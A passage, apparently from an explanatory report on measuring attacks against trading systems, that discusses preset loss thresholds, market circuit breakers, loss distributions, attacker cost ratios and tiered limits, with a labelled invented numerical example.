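A threshold lets people and machines act before they know the cause. An exchange can't verify a headline in 15 seconds, but it can detect that a price has reached its limit, and the five-minute pause gives traders time to check. Waiting for a careful estimate of the damage would let the loss grow.

Fixing the limit in advance also stops people from choosing one that suits the result. A research team that decides to treat a loss above 2% of capital as serious can't later raise the figure to 5% to make its system look safe. A trader with a preset limit is also less likely to keep a losing position open in the hope that it will recover.

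Common definitions make events easier to count and compare. LULD pauses rose by 22% in 2025, while the number of securities in the plan's figures grew by only about 3%, so new listings can't explain most of the rise. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reports that EU supervisors counted 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. Only 10% were related to cybersecurity, so the total doesn't measure damage from attacks.

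### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Researchers who have run an attack many times can report the whole distribution of losses instead of checking whether the average exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, one attack on a $1 million account costs the owner $2,000 every time. A second attack costs nothing in 99 attempts out of 100 and $150,000 in the remaining one.

| Measure | Steady attack | Rare attack |
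|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $2,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss per attempt | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Chance of losing more than $1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than $100,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Attacker's cost per attempt | $500 | $10 |
| Expected loss per dollar the attacker spends | $4 | $150 |

A cut-off of $1,000 makes the steady attack look far worse, while a cut-off of $10,000 flags only the rare one. The distribution of losses shows both risks, but estimating it takes many runs. Fifty tests of the rare attack have about a 60% chance of showing no loss. Researchers can also report the worst reachable loss, as Wang and Saxena did for options agents.

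The expected loss per attempt helps an owner decide how much to spend on a defence. If an owner expects 50 attempts a year, a filter that stops the steady attack saves $100,000 and one that stops the rare attack saves an average of $75,000. An owner who could not survive a $150,000 loss might sensibly buy protection against the rare attack first. The number of attempts is usually the least reliable figure in the calculation, because many attacks go unnoticed.

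Dividing the loss by the attacker's cost shows which attacks are cheap for the damage they do, and few are much cheaper than the rest. In Miot's simulated order book, the ratio was only about 1.2, because the attacker lost almost as much as the market maker. A false social-media post costs almost nothing, so its ratio can be very high even if the loss is small. The ratio leaves out the attacker's profit, which may matter more to a thief than to someone who wants to cause disruption.

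Several cut-offs can be as quick to apply as a single threshold while keeping more information about the size of a loss. A fund could investigate after losing 1% of its capital to a suspected attack, reduce its positions at 3% and stop trading at 5%, with separate limits for a day, a month and a year. Brokers already do something similar with orders. FINRA's guidance distinguishes soft blocks, which hold an order until a person reviews it, from hard blocks, which stop it. More limits mean more false alarms, so the lowest ones work best when they trigger a quick check, such as comparing the news the system received with a second source.
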